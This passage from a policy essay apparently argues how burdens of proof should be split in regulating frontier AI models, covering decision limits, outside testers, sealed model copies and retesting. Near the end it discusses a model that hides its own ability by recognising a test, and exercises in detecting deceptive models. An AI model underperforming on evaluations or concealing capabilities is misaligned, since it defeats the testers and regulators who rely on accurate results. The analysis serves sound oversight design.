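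Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic’s AI models sparks criticism* (2026) reports that both supporters and opponents of AI regulation criticised the order. Anthropic disputed that the technique the government had flagged was dangerous, and pointed out that rival models could do the same. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) complained that the country had "no neutral way to settle it".

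People who distrust a government veto can point to this case. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and could threaten free expression. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank, describes how one administration might ask a developer seeking approval to show that its model won't help build cyberweapons, and a later one might ask it to explain why the model disagrees with federal policy.

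Third Way replies that the government already has a veto in practice, so the choice is whether to set rules for it. It wants decisions to be time-limited, as reversible as possible, and as transparent as practicable. In June, Anthropic had no published decision limit to meet. Such a limit would help because it binds the regulator too. If 30 or fewer successes out of 200 prove compliance, an official who dislikes the company still has to accept a score of 28.

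This protection is much weaker if the limit is secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the federal order on AI for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the classified standard and decide which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which take no money from AI developers, act as outside assessors.

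A deadline matters as much as a decision limit. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal under which a federal testing centre, CAISI, would have to evaluate models before release, but developers could release them if CAISI missed the deadline. This rule gives the developer the benefit of the doubt when the agency is too understaffed to finish in time. If developers had to wait instead, a slow or hostile agency could block a model without finding anything wrong with it. A fair deadline therefore needs a tester with enough staff to meet it, and perhaps a judge who can extend it for a stated reason.

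### The "trust but verify" compromise

California's SB 53 falls somewhere between a veto and self-regulation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) had recommended a "trust but verify" approach. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains how governments could put that approach into practice.

They start from an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that an early rule may lock in a bad policy, while a late one may leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies have much of the expertise, so SB 53 trusts them to choose their precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check what they claim. The rules also produce evidence that later lawmakers can use. (One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.)

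This divides the burdens much as the EU's chemicals rules do, where companies have to produce data but the state usually has to persuade the decision-maker. It is a sensible way to learn how far tests can be trusted. But it doesn't settle how to treat a score of 12 out of 50, because a developer who reports that score honestly has complied with the law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without required outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in egregious cases.

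Singer and colleagues agree that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Demand for outside testers is growing. Johnson (2026) writes in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

### Matching the rule to the consequence

The older precedents differ mainly because their consequences differ, and an AI developer can face several kinds of consequence over the same model.

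Deciding whether to release a model is most like deciding whether to approve a drug. The company wants to expose the public to something new, it can run the trials, and a mistaken refusal is easier to reverse than a catastrophe. Doubt should therefore count against the developer, as it did under the FDA's diabetes rule. But the long delay to the diabetes drug alogliptin is a reason to check how much evidence such a rule demands.

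A fine or a ban for exceeding a limit is more like a drink-driving or doping case. The state is accusing someone, so it should have to prove a breach. Otherwise a company could pay a large fine for a model that scored 6 out of 50 and was probably well under the limit.

The three zones that American workplace inspectors use suit results that are neither clearly below nor clearly above a limit. Inspectors call such a result a "possible overexposure", and it doesn't oblige the employer to do anything. For an AI model that may be dangerous, though, a result in the middle zone should lead to precautions as well as another test.

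A developer should have to pass a test before it gives a new model wide access to tools or networks inside the company, as well as just before release. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes badly designed experiments in the summer of 2026 that used unreleased models and led to cyberattacks on the company Hugging Face and on government websites. A test just before release would have come too late to prevent those attacks. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) also calls for safeguards to cover risky uses out of public view.

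### A mixed design

Under the combined rule, an independent body sets the limit and publishes the decision limits in advance. The developer has to prove compliance before releasing a model with ordinary safeguards, and the state has to prove a breach before punishing anyone for exceeding the limit. If a result proves neither, the model needs stronger safeguards and more testing.

The rule also caps the uncertainty so that developers can't gain from imprecise tests. For example, a test might count only if a model at half the limit would pass it at least 95% of the time. A test with 50 tasks falls well short of this, but about 150 tasks are enough.

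The regulator, not the developer, assigns the outside testers, and developers pay for them through a common fund. The testers keep some tasks secret. They also need to be able to train the model further and to use a version without safety training, or they will have no advantage over attackers.

The regulator can check how good the testers are by giving them models that someone else has trained to hide a known skill. Wasil and colleagues suggest a similar exercise, in which developers try to pick out deceptive models from others that behave identically. If the testers recover 80% of the hidden skill, they can correct for the rest, as a food laboratory corrects for toxin it fails to extract. A true rate of 20% would then show up as 16%, and the developer would need 23 or fewer successes out of 200, instead of 30 or fewer. The state would still need 50 to prove a breach, because a success shows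 real ability however weak the elicitation.

The developer keeps a sealed copy of each version it tests, along with the tools and settings it used. Unlike an athlete's urine sample, a stored model doesn't degrade, so testers can examine it again years later with better methods. The copies need strong protection against theft, which may be the most expensive part of the arrangement.

The rule has to fix the number of tests in advance. Suppose a developer could run 50 tasks first, and then another 150 if the result was inconclusive, with decision limits of 5 and 30 successes. A model at exactly 20% would then have about an 8% chance of passing, instead of 5%. Allowing a second round requires a stricter decision limit to offset this increase.

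### How the design performs

The table gives the chance that a 200-task test proves a model compliant when the decision limit is 23 successes. The second column is the share of the model's ability that the testers draw out.

| True success rate | Ability drawn out | Proves compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 97% |
| 18% | 80% | 14% |
| 30% | 80% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 50% | 10% |
| 30% | 33% | 80% |

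The model at 10% does far better than it did with 50 tasks, even after the correction. The model at 18% is lawful, but it usually falls in the middle zone and gets safeguards it doesn't strictly need. This wrongful restriction is tolerable if the safeguards are filters that block a few harmless questions, but it would be harder to justify if they kept the model off the market for a year.

The serious failure is in the last row, where the testers recovered 80% of a planted skill but only a third of the model's own ability, perhaps because the model recognised the test. The correction helps, since the model passes four times in five instead of the 99% of the time it would have passed at a decision limit of 30. But a correction can't be better than the exercise it is based on, and a skill that researchers have hidden may be easier to find than one that a model hides by itself.

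The sealed copy addresses this case because the same version can be retested. If better methods appear a year later and it now scores 60 out of 200, the developer has to add safeguards or withdraw the model, but pays no fine if it gave the first testers everything they needed. If the developer hid failed runs or withheld tools, the state can punish it for that without having to prove the model's true rate.

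A retest can't undo harm that has already happened, and it helps little once a model's weights are public, because thousands of people may already have a copy. A developer who plans to publish the weights should therefore have to pass with a wider guard band, and the model should be tested after the testers have tried to train the dangerous skill into it.
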